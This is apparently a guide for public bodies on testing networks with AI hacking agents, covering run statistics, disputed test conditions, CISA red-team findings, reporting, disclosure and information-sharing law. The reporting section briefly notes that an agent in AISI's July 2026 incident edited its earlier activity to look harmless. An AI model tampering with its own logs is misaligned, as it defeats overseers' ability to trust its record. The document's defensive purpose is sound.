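If a person can reproduce an agent's attack, a single success proves that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would find it. An agent's results can vary between attempts, even on the same network. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's The Last Ones range in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six of ten. Someone who ran either version only once could have concluded that it always succeeds or that it can't do the task.

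If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of success in each run, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 88 per cent. An agency that paid for a single run would see no successful attack nine times out of ten, on a system that a persistent attacker would probably break into.

In practice, the agency knows the results and wants to estimate the chance. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At a true rate of 78 per cent, twelve straight successes would occur only about one time in twenty, and at any lower rate they would be rarer still. By the same reasoning, no successes in twelve runs put the true rate below about 22 per cent. The table gives the limits for other numbers of runs:

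| Runs | If all succeed, the true rate is above | If none succeed, the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

One run therefore gives almost no information about the rate. Even twelve failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 22 per cent per attempt, which would give an attacker better than even odds of getting in within three attempts. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, the agency needs 59 failed runs in a row, which would cost roughly $10,000 in model fees at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. This may be reasonable for a national payments system but is probably too much for a library catalogue.

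Small samples also make it hard to compare models or defences. The two versions of Mythos Preview had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, six of them by the newer version. If the nine successes had been distributed at random among the attempts, the newer version would have had six or more about 18 per cent of the time. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that it was better.

The same limits apply to the reports that a pipeline filters out before a person sees them. An engineer can pick 20 of the discarded reports at random and check them. If all 20 were rightly discarded, up to about 14 per cent of the rest could still describe real weaknesses. If even one of the 20 describes a real weakness, the agency should loosen the filter or check more of the discarded reports.

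#### Deciding what counts as a failure

An organiser needs to decide before the test how to count runs that stop early, so that the testing firm can't choose after it has seen the results. An infrastructure fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy, and the other 11 succeeded. The lower limit on the true success rate is about 76 per cent if that run is left out and about 66 per cent if it counts as a failure. AISI was right to leave it out if the fault was unrelated to the model.

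A time limit can also make a slow success count as a failure. Constantin reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures. A report that an agent did not get in should always state how much time and money the agent had, as in "did not get in within 24 hours and $200".

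#### When runs are not independent

All of these calculations assume that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. Testers can break this assumption without noticing. In AISI's July 2026 incident, agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so later runs had an advantage. The chance of success also changes if the tester rewrites the instructions after a failure or the provider updates the model during testing. Testers can avoid most of these problems by rebuilding the environment before every run and fixing the model version and instructions at the start.

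Runs against the same agency can share a cause of success or failure that is hard to remove. Suppose one agency in ten has a certain flaw, and an agent always finds the flaw where it exists but can't break in without it. Across many agencies, its success rate is 10 per cent. But 20 runs against a single agency will either all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success is still 10 per cent, rather than the 88 per cent expected if the runs were independent. More runs help when the agent's choices vary by chance, but not when it lacks a skill or the network lacks the flaw.

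For the same reason, Zero Energy's twelve successes apply to one network in one configuration, so they don't show that the success rate against company networks in general is above 78 per cent. One run on each of twelve different networks would give a better estimate of that rate. This matters less to a public body that cares only about its own network, but it should check whether the successful runs all used the same route. If they did, it has learned little about its network beyond that one weakness.

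### Objections to test results

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct a biased set-up, because a set-up that favours the attacker will do so in every run. Officials who receive an alarming or reassuring result should expect someone to challenge the test conditions. They can often settle the argument with a second test that changes only the disputed condition.

#### No defenders were present

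Testing without defenders makes an attacker look more successful than it would be in practice. How much more depends on how noisy the agent is and how closely anyone watches the network. At an agency with one analyst on call at night, the difference may be small. An agent that faces no opposition also has little reason to be quiet, so a noisy run does not prove that defenders would have caught it.

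For the second test, the organisers keep the same agent, network and starting access and put a blue team on duty. They should plan for several runs. If the agent succeeded in all twelve runs without defenders and in five of twelve with them, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but a fall from twelve to nine could easily be luck.

Twelve defended runs would occupy the blue team for weeks, so most agencies will need a method that takes less staff time. They can feed the logs from an undefended run into their normal monitoring system and ask analysts who have not seen the agent's own record what they notice and when. This shows whether the team would have detected the attack, but not whether they would have stopped it.

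#### The model's safeguards were off

Testing an AI model with its safeguards off overstates the danger from a criminal using an ordinary public account, but not from an intruder using an unrestricted model.

Unrestricted models are only months behind closed ones. AISI found that the most cyber-capable open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks and one from November 2025 on its longer cyber ranges. The gap is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models from 2025. Zero Energy is a long task, so seven months is the better estimate. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model with about GPT-6.2 Astra's skill by the middle of 2027. A result with safeguards off is therefore a reasonable forecast of what criminals could do next year, even where it overstates what an ordinary criminal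 can do today.

A test has the opposite bias when a public body's own tester uses a model with its safeguards on, because a clean result may mean only that the model refused. The tester should repeat the test with the safeguards off and count refusals separately from failed attacks. If the provider won't switch the safeguards off, an open-weight model on the tester's own hardware is a reasonable but weaker substitute. The account used can also affect the result, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it judges to be higher risk. A vetted testing firm may therefore get more help from the same model than a suspected criminal would.

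#### The starting access was unrealistic

A test will overstate the danger an agent poses if the agent starts with more access than an intruder could plausibly obtain. This may have happened on Zero Energy because of AISI's setup error. Giving the agent no starting access may understate the danger, since real intruders can steal a supplier's credentials.

It helps to separate the chance that an intruder gets a foothold from the chance that they go further. If an agent reaches the licensing agency's case files in 80 per cent of runs from an ordinary staff account, and an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of stealing such an account in a given year, the chance of a theft of files by this route is 8 per cent a year, not 80. Both starting figures are invented, and the chance of account theft is very hard to estimate, so the agency should use the calculation not as a forecast but to decide whether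 to work on protecting accounts or on limiting what a stolen account can reach.

Before paying for another test, someone should read the log to see whether the agent used the disputed access. If it didn't, the objection probably makes little difference. If it did, the second test should remove that access and change nothing else. If the agent still gets in, it didn't need the access, and the objection fails. If the agent can't get in, the agency can test separately how an intruder might obtain the access, for example through a simulated phishing campaign.

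#### The next model will be better

Old results tend to understate what attackers can do. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow more than fivefold between two annual tests. Growth may be even faster. The UK's AI minister told Parliament that the most recent models were well above that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

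This affects clean results much more than successful attacks. A reproduced weakness remains real until someone fixes it, however old the model that found it. But if AISI had stopped after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had a clean result for Zero Energy that the same company's next generation of models overturned. Officials should trust a clean report less with every major model release.

The agency can easily repeat the first test with the new model if it has saved the staging environment, instructions, starting access and time limit. If it switches to an updated copy of the network at the same time, it won't know whether a different result came from the new model or the network changes. It can avoid this by running the new model on the saved copy first, then on the updated one.

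Few public bodies can afford to answer all four objections, so they should choose a follow-up test whose result could change a decision. If the first test found a route to the case files, the agency will close it even if critics dispute the test conditions, so it can skip the argument about safeguards. If the agency is deciding whether to fund night monitoring, a test with defenders taking part is worth paying for. If the first test found nothing, the best choice is usually to try a newer model and more starting access, changing one at a time.

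## Weaknesses that red teams find in public bodies

Official red teams and auditors have examined many public bodies, and their results suggest what a new test is likely to find. The red teams in the published cases were human, so their results help in planning against AI agents only if agents exploit the same weaknesses.

### CISA's test of two organisations

On 25 August 2026, CISA published an advisory called *A Tale of Two SOCs*. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors and responds to alerts. CISA's red team attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods, and the two responded very differently, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

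CISA named neither organisation. Organisation A is in the US Government Services and Facilities Sector, so it is very probably a public body. Organisation B is a water and wastewater utility. Many American water utilities are publicly owned, but the published accounts don't identify this one's owner. Bennet (2026) reported in *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* that both organisations had asked for the test.

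The Hacker News, Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) and Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, between them give this picture:

| | Organisation A (government services) | Organisation B (water) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | None | None at first, then an ordinary machine that B's own staff provided |
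| Way in | Default passwords on a web application let the team send phishing e-mails from an internal address and reach four workstations | Phishing e-mails gave the team three workstations |
| Path inside | A misconfigured certificate service gave the team administrator's rights, and plain-text passwords opened sensitive business systems | A plain-text password for a service account led to control of the Windows domain |
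| Path in the cloud | Access keys that never expired, and applications with excessive permissions | An account without multifactor authentication, then an application that could read every employee's e-mail |
| Detection | Alerts appeared, but nobody acted on them | Staff isolated the workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and later a gateway to the industrial control network |
| Outcome | Full compromise, unnoticed until CISA told the organisation | Full compromise from the second foothold, but no entry to the control systems |

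Organisation A's analysts were receiving thousands of false alarms, many with a higher severity rating than the real alerts. They looked at one alert that the red team had triggered on a management server, but they could not find out who owned the server, and they marked the alert as false. The organisation had several SOCs that could not see each other's alerts, and its analysts had no written procedure for escalating a problem. The red team read SOC e-mails to check whether anyone had noticed its activity.

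The headline of Starks (2026), *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, is fair about detection but could make a water manager overconfident. Organisation B stopped the first intrusion. Its staff then deliberately let the red team back in, and the team used that access to take over the domain. The second half of the test therefore shows what an intruder could do if B's analysts missed the phishing e-mail.

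*CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, attributes B's fast response to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act. It says a bigger budget was not the reason, but gives no spending figures. The explanation is plausible, since A also had detection tools that worked well enough to raise alerts.

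Neither organisation had a mature way to cancel access tokens. A cloud service issues these when someone signs in, and they can keep working after staff have disconnected the person's laptop. An agency that copies B's 20-minute isolation could therefore still leave the intruder with access to its e-mail. In a drill, the controllers should keep the containment clock running until someone has checked the cloud accounts too.

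### The SILENTSHIELD assessment

In 2023, CISA tested a large federal agency for about eight months without notifying the agency's defenders, under a programme called SILENTSHIELD. It published the results in 2024.

The red team first got in through a known flaw in a web server that the agency had failed to patch for three months. This gave it lasting access to one part of the network, but it could not move into the Windows part because it had no passwords there. It got into the Windows part separately, through phishing, and found a file of administrators' passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts had kept the same password for more than eight years. The team took over the whole domain and then used the agency's trusted connections to reach a machine at another federal organisation.

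After five months the red team began the planned second phase, in which it told the SOC about the intrusion and worked with the defenders. The agency did not appear to be investigating at that point, although there had been many signs of the intrusion. Security software had blocked several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. A fault in another tool sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in one afternoon without raising an alarm. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behaviour, but the SOC did not know about their work.

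CISA described a similar failure in 2023. It said the organisation had a mature security programme but never noticed the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, did keep the team out of one sensitive system.

These few cases can't show how common a weakness is across government. CISA has published results for at least five organisations since 2023, including another infrastructure operator in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, and at least three of them had asked to be tested. Official evidence may also become scarcer, because CISA has ended six free assessments for infrastructure operators over concerns about its workload, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*.

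### What auditors have found

Auditors cover far more systems than red teams, but in less depth. They check whether an organisation has the right controls, which doesn't show whether an attacker could get past them.

In the first year of GovAssure, from April 2023 to July 2024, 35 UK departments assessed 72 systems that they considered critical to their most important services. Independent reviewers checked 58 of them. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that the reviewers found low levels of maturity in basic controls, including keeping track of what a department owns, monitoring it for attacks and planning how to respond. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

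GovAssure left out legacy systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. Of these, they rated 63 red for the likelihood and impact of failure, and 120 had no fully funded plan to fix them. The government therefore had the least detailed information about systems that often have known flaws and no supplier to repair them.

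More recent documents suggest only slow progress. In January 2026, a minister told Parliament that GovAssure offered an unprecedented picture of resilience but that the government had to do far more (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK Government's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published the same month, concedes that existing infrastructure too often lets the government down. The Record reports that the plan aims for a clear inventory of ageing systems rather than mass replacement. Even the inventory is late. In May, the date for a new approach to collecting data on legacy systems moved from June to autumn 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Understanding our digital systems*. In June, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) still found outdated and insecure systems to be common across the public sector.

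The National Audit Office's figures exclude local government, so they may not describe a council's position. Central government extended its vulnerability scanning to local authorities in July 2025. Scanning may identify the servers a council needs to patch without testing whether anyone would respond to an alarm at night.

Auditors gave the US Department of Veterans Affairs 19 security recommendations in July 2026, only two of which were new (Jamison, 2026, *VA FISMA Audit Flags Security Gaps, Issues 19 Recommendations*). When a public body fixes its weaknesses this slowly, an old report is a good guide to what an intruder will find today.

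### Seven kinds of weakness

The findings fall into seven groups. Different tests reveal them, and a faster attacker makes some of them much worse than others:

| Weakness | Test most likely to reveal it | Effect of an attacker at AI speed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed or old systems | Vulnerability scan, then a penetration test to see where each flaw leads | Much worse, because there is less time to patch |
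| Weak identity controls | Penetration test from an ordinary account, including the cloud | Worse, because an agent can search more files and try more accounts |
| Flat networks | Assumed breach simulation | Worse, because an intruder spreads before staff can isolate anything |
| Missing logs | Drill in which staff reconstruct the attack | Mixed |
| Alerts nobody acts on | Covert red team exercise | Little change if nobody ever looks, much worse if they look late |
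| Supplier and partner access | Penetration test that starts with a supplier's credentials | Worse, because one supplier leads to many customers |
| Slow decisions | Tabletop exercise for who decides, drill for how long it takes | Much worse |

#### Getting in and moving around

Patching delays are more dangerous now than they were in 2023. After the SILENTSHIELD team told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server, the agency took more than two weeks to apply the fix. Attack code for the flaw became public around that time, and CISA learned that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, though CISA doesn't specify where. A delay that long would give attackers time to use systems like exploit_agent, which turn published fixes into attacks.

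Identity weaknesses are the most consistent finding. Organisation A, Organisation B and the federal agency all stored important passwords in plain text. The two organisations in the 2026 test also lacked Conditional Access for workload identities, a Microsoft feature that restricts how software accounts can sign in. CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use it, according to Expert Insights. A penetration test that covers only the office network would miss this gap.

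On a flat network, almost any machine can connect to any other. At the federal agency, even the most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection, so the red team could move freely once it had the right accounts. Organisation B did better at the edge of its control network, where the gateway could not connect out to the internet, so the red team's software could not contact the team. A barrier like this works at any hour and however fast the attacker moves, so it is especially useful to an agency with one analyst on call.

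Supplier and partner connections are harder to test. CISA notes that regular assessments rarely cover routes between organisations because of legal agreements and questions over who owns the network. Attacks on suppliers can severely disrupt public services. After a 2024 attack on a pathology supplier in London, two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to the National Audit Office.

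#### Noticing and responding

The federal agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days. When the SOC learned of the intrusion after about 150 days, the records of the first two or three months would already have been deleted. Short retention matters less against an attacker who steals data and demands a ransom within ten hours, because the logs cover the whole attack, than against spies who get in quickly and then stay for months. A drill can expose the problem if the controllers ask staff to work out what the attacker did first from the logs alone.

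The published cases suggest that planners shouldn't take comfort from evidence that AI agents are noisy, because a noisy attack can still go unanswered. The SILENTSHIELD team switched to less sophisticated methods to attract attention, and the agency still didn't respond. At Organisation A, a burst of extra alerts would have joined thousands of others. Only a covert exercise properly tests whether staff would notice an attack and respond to it.

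Faster attacks do the most harm where defenders are only slightly too slow. Organisation B took at most 20 minutes to isolate a workstation, while the quickest ARTEX intrusions took three hours to gain privileged access. The federal agency had not responded after five months, so a slow attacker would have succeeded too. Most public bodies probably fall between the two, and for them an hour's delay in getting permission can determine whether they stop an attack in time.

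Staff shortages cause some of this delay. In 2023-24, one in three cyber security roles in UK central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. At the federal agency, defenders also had no process for taking a server offline to examine it without disrupting operations.

### What an automated attacker would reach first

The order in which an attacker finds weaknesses depends on its starting access. An agent with no access will meet internet-facing systems first, and the easiest to attack are those with default passwords or published flaws, like Organisation A's web application. Finding them takes little skill, and an attacker can check thousands of organisations for the same fault. *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 100 such water systems in the United States in July 2026. The wider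 campaign had links to Iran. Whatever part AI played, the attacks show that exposed systems are targeted in bulk.

An agent that starts with a staff account or a supplier's credentials can skip the outer defences, and will probably look next for stored passwords and accounts with too many permissions. An attacker who came in through an exposed server would need the same things, so a public body that can examine only one group of controls thoroughly should choose identity controls.

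### Whether old findings still predict AI attacks

If CISA is right that AI frameworks leave attackers' techniques unchanged, the findings of human red teams should still predict what agents will exploit. SILENTSHIELD offers some support for this, since CISA concluded from it that nearly all adversaries take the same basic steps, such as gaining more permissions and abusing credentials.

The record of AI attacks so far fits these findings well. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's list of ordinary weaknesses, from poorly protected accounts to gaps in monitoring, closely resembles those in CISA's advisories. Storm-0940 abused application credentials in the cloud, where CISA's red team found both organisations weak. In the Stanford study, ARTEMIS found systems with default passwords, as the red team did at Organisation A.

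However, some of this agreement was bound to occur, because red teams copy real attackers, AI models learn from what people have written about attacks, and a category like "poorly protected accounts" is broad enough to fit most intrusions. For a stricter check, a public body can give an AI agent a copy of its network without last year's red team report, then count how many steps in the agent's successful routes used a weakness from that report. If eight in ten did, the report is still a good guide, but if only three did, the body needs a new one.

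#### Chained minor flaws

An agent may combine flaws that the old report listed separately as minor, as in the five-step path through AISI's cloud platform. A list of 20 minor flaws contains 190 possible pairs and 15,504 possible sets of five. Nearly all of these combinations are useless to an attacker. An agent can explore many more of them than a human tester, who can explore only a handful in two weeks.

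People chain flaws too. The SILENTSHIELD team went from an unpatched server to an old backup file, then to a weak password, and then to an account that controlled that whole part of the network. The objection therefore applies mainly to audits and scans, which produce lists of flaws. It should apply less to a red team report that describes complete routes, although the report will not contain every route.

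#### Previously unknown vulnerabilities

AI models have begun to find previously unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Older reports cannot list these flaws, which makes predictions about how an attacker will get in less reliable. Predictions about what the attacker will do next are less affected, because an intruder who enters through an unknown flaw still has to find passwords, move between machines and avoid the analysts. Findings about plain-text passwords and ignored alerts should therefore stay useful for longer than a list of unpatched servers.

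Defenders can also miss familiar techniques when the tools leave traces they haven't seen before. After the federal agency's defenders found one of the red team's tools, they wrote a rule that caught several similar ones but missed the six other kinds the team was using. They were used to an internal red team with predictable habits. An AI agent that writes new tools for each attack could cause the same problem, so a record of detecting past testers is weak evidence that defenders would detect such an agent. CISA recommends watching for unusual behaviour instead of signs of particular tools.

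#### Many targets at once

A red team normally tests one organisation, so its report can't show what happens when an attacker tries every public body. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 public bodies have a certain flaw. A human crew that picks ten bodies at random each month will find one with the flaw about every five months, and any one body has a 1 per cent chance of being tried in a given month. An automated attacker that tries all 1,000 in a month will reach all 20 with the flaw.

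Human attackers may have ignored a small authority because it wasn't worth their time, and an old report may therefore have rated its flaws as unlikely to be exploited. Of the three objections, this one affects the most findings, since it applies even when the agent uses only known techniques. A public body can still use the old report as a list of flaws, but it should reconsider every "low likelihood" rating that assumed attackers wouldn't spend time on it.

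## Reporting the results

The report on an AI-run test goes to engineers, who need enough detail to repeat the attack, and to a director, who may read it for only ten minutes. A practical layout is a two-page summary, then the test conditions, the findings and a restricted annex with the evidence.

### What the report should contain

The conditions come before the findings because readers can't interpret a result without them:

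- Scope: the systems tested, whether they were live or staging copies, and the attack routes that the rules of engagement closed.
- Attacker profile: the goal, starting access and other settings, with any changes made during the test.
- Model: its exact name and version, and the agent software around it.
- Safeguards: on or off, the type of account, and how often the model refused.
- Runs: how many the tester started, and how many succeeded, failed or stopped early, with the limits on time and money.
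- Human help: every hint, correction and approval.
- Timeline: when the agent reached each stage, with time spent waiting for approvals shown separately.
- Evidence: what a second person needs to reproduce each finding.
- Severity: a rating, and the harm to the service or the public that justifies it.
- What the defenders saw: each alert, when it appeared and what staff did about it, or a plain statement that no defenders took part.
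- Fixes: the recommended repair, a date, and an owner who controls the system or its budget.

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a human tester's notes, including its instructions and every command and response. The tester should store this log where the agent can't change it, since one agent in AISI's July 2026 incident edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The log may contain working passwords and personal data, so it needs tighter access controls than the report and a deletion date. The agent's own account of its reasons is not evidence. The report should mark which passages a person has checked.

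A statement of failed runs is just as important. A firm that runs an agent 20 times and describes only the one success hides how hard the weakness was to find. The statement should also list any actions outside the agreed scope, including near-misses.

#### An example entry

This invented finding comes from the fictional licensing agency's penetration test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An ordinary staff account can reach all case files |
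| Conditions | Staging copy, safeguards on, no human hints |
| Runs | Six: four reached the files, one ran out of time at 24 hours, one ended when the model refused to continue |
| Fastest route | 6 hours 40 minutes from the first sign-in |
| Cause | A shared folder holds the password of a maintenance account that can read every file |
| Evidence | Logs of runs 1, 2, 4 and 6. A second tester repeated the steps, then confirmed the same permissions on the live server without opening any records |
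| Severity | Critical: any stolen staff account could expose every licence holder's records |
| What defenders saw | One alert. An analyst who later reviewed the logs without knowing about the attack dismissed it as routine maintenance |
| Fix | Change the password and remove it from the folder within one day. Restrict the account within two weeks |
| Owner | Head of case systems |

If the tester counts the refusal as a failure, there were four successes in six runs, and the true success rate is above about 27 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the tester leaves that run out, the lower limit rises to about 34 per cent. The agency would make the same repair either way, but someone comparing this result with next year's needs to know which figure to use.

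### Who must be told, and when

The tester should report a critical weakness by phone as soon as someone has confirmed it, and not save it for the final report. The agency can agree the rest of the order before the test:

| Who | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | The same day for a critical finding | The full finding and a temporary way to block it |
| Agency head | The same day if live records or an essential service are at risk, otherwise with the final report | The possible harm, and any decision only they can make |
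| Supplier | As soon as a person confirms that the fault is in its product or service | Enough detail to reproduce the fault |
| National cyber agency | When other organisations may have the same weakness, or at once if there are signs of a real intruder | The affected product, and whether a fix exists |
| Other bodies with the same system | As soon as there is something they can do about it | How to check for the fault and block it |
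| Auditors | With the final report, and again when repairs are overdue | The findings, owners and dates |
| Legislators or elected members | In a regular summary, or a private briefing if they must approve money | The overall risk and the cost of reducing it |

Other public bodies that use the same product are the easiest to forget, because nobody at the agency is responsible for them. If switching off one feature would protect them, they should be told before the supplier repairs the product, which may take months. The national agency can pass on that advice without naming the body that ran the test.

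#### Handling markings

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it.

| Label | Who may see it | Example from the licensing agency |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A briefing on a route into the case files that is still open |
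| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The full test report |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning to the backup supplier, which may have to alert its customers |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Advice to other licensing agencies |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The published summary |

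A recipient who wants to share information more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. The labels are a convention with no legal force, so they don't replace government classification or override a freedom of information request. A short GREEN notice is usually better than marking the whole report RED, which can leave nobody able to use it.

#### Telling a software maker

When the flaw is in a commercial or open-source product, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and the two agree when to publish. Many finders allow about 90 days before publishing, or less if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker doesn't answer, a national cyber agency can often intervene. The testing contract should specify whether the testing firm or the public body reports the flaw, because otherwise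 each may assume the other has done it.

AI agents make the release date of the fix more important, because attackers can use systems like exploit_agent on the fix as soon as it is out. The public body can ask the maker not to release it on a Friday evening, and ask the national agency to warn other users that an urgent update is coming.

### When a finding is evidence of a real intrusion

While looking for ways into a system, a tester may find evidence suggesting that someone has already broken in, such as an administrator's account created two months before the test or a sign-in that does not appear in the agent's log. The tester should then stop the agent, preserve the records and hand the matter to the incident response team. Investigators can use the agent's log to separate the test's traces from the intruder's.

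A real intrusion can trigger legal reporting deadlines that an ordinary finding does not. In the UK, an organisation must normally tell the data protection regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. US federal agencies report incidents to CISA under separate rules with shorter deadlines.

A wider US reporting duty is still pending. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA's rule to put the duty into effect was not finalized in September as forecast, and has been under White House review since 1 October (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing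 Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its existing incident form and now asks for techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). A tester who labels findings with the same catalogue gives staff practice in the terms they would need in a real incident.

The 2022 Act does not cover events that a tester causes in good faith at the system owner's request. But if an agent strays into another organisation's network, that organisation has made no such request and may have its own reporting duties, so it needs to be called immediately.

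### Sharing information in the United States

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies, agencies and foreign partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses involving AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. It draws on CISA's two tabletop exercises about attacks on AI systems, the second of which tested a draft of the playbook. Because of this focus, it is of limited help when an AI agent breaks into an ordinary payroll server. It is more useful when a test uncovers a flaw in an AI product or when the agent itself misbehaves.

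The playbook predates both the 2026 attacks and the summer's incidents with agents under test, and there is no public sign of an update. CISA's web page on the exercises still describes the playbook as future work. A public body should check the playbook's contacts before relying on them.

#### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("CISA 2015", which is separate from the agency CISA) protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information with the government or each other. For a public body, it mainly affects how much suppliers and testing firms are willing to tell it. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), notes that information shared under the law is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements, and that personal information must be removed before sharing.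 The law applies to threat indicators and defensive measures, so it may not cover the whole of a county's test report.

The law lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), on the law firm blog Wiley Connect, describes the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. The retroactive renewal may protect what companies shared during the gaps, but a company deciding whether to share in October 2025 could not have counted on it.

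A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 extended the cyber information-sharing law to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The House's version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate's does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has refused to support a long renewal without new limits on officials' dealings with social media companies.

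The lapses seem to have done less damage than supporters of the law feared. The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) quotes a CISA official during the first lapse. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a year later Michael Daniel, who heads an alliance of companies that share threat data, had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Both statements are impressions from people whose own sharing arrangements already worked, so they are little help in judging how the lapses affected a small supplier whose lawyer advised it not to share.

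The law doesn't specifically address AI, which adds further doubt. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what defenders need. A finding such as a password in a shared folder should cause little difficulty, since the weakness is the same whoever finds it.

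#### State and local governments

The main channel for state and local bodies is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a non-profit service that alerts its members when one of them meets a new threat. It was free, and more than 18,500 government entities used it. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, and the remaining federal money ended that September, according to *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (National Association of Counties, 2026).

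MS-ISAC now charges for membership. Sixteen states have memberships that cover every level of government within the state, so a county should check whether it already belongs before paying. If it doesn't, it may be able to pay with a federal cyber security grant, according to *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, an announcement from the Center for Internet Security, MS-ISAC's parent organisation. A Senate bill from June 2026 would restore MS-ISAC's federal funding, as GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reports, and CSIS has urged Congress to extend the state and local grants through fiscal year 2035.

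CISA is also sending fewer alerts, which Daniel attributes to lower staffing and funding. The bodies that can't afford a subscription probably have the fewest staff to look for warnings elsewhere. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used local government software should therefore send its notice through the supplier and the state's cyber office as well as MS-ISAC.

### Whether to publish

Publishing results reaches organisations that private notices miss, including those that nobody knew were using the same system. It also lets the public see whether an agency fixes the problems it finds, and lets other testers learn from the methods. Much of what planners know about ignored alerts and stored passwords comes from advisories that CISA chose to publish. AISI likewise published an account of its own July 2026 incident so that other organisations could tighten their test environments before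 they had a similar one.

A report can help attackers, and how much it helps depends on how detailed it is. An attacker with an AI agent learns almost nothing from reading that government systems have weak passwords, because the agent would try weak passwords anyway. A report that names the agency, the product and a flaw that has not been fixed would save the attacker most of the search for a way in.

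Publication can also make people less candid. A manager who expects a bad result to make headlines has a reason to ask for a narrow scope, an old model or a single run. The organisations in CISA's tests might not have volunteered if CISA had planned to name them. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it is a serious concern because a test that avoids the worst systems produces little useful information to publish.

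Three compromises are common:

| Form | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised | Can describe the whole attack, so engineers elsewhere can learn from it | The public can't hold the agency to account, and readers may guess which agency it is |
| Delayed | Can name the agency and give details once the repairs are done | Others stay exposed in the meantime, and an agency that never finishes its repairs may never publish |
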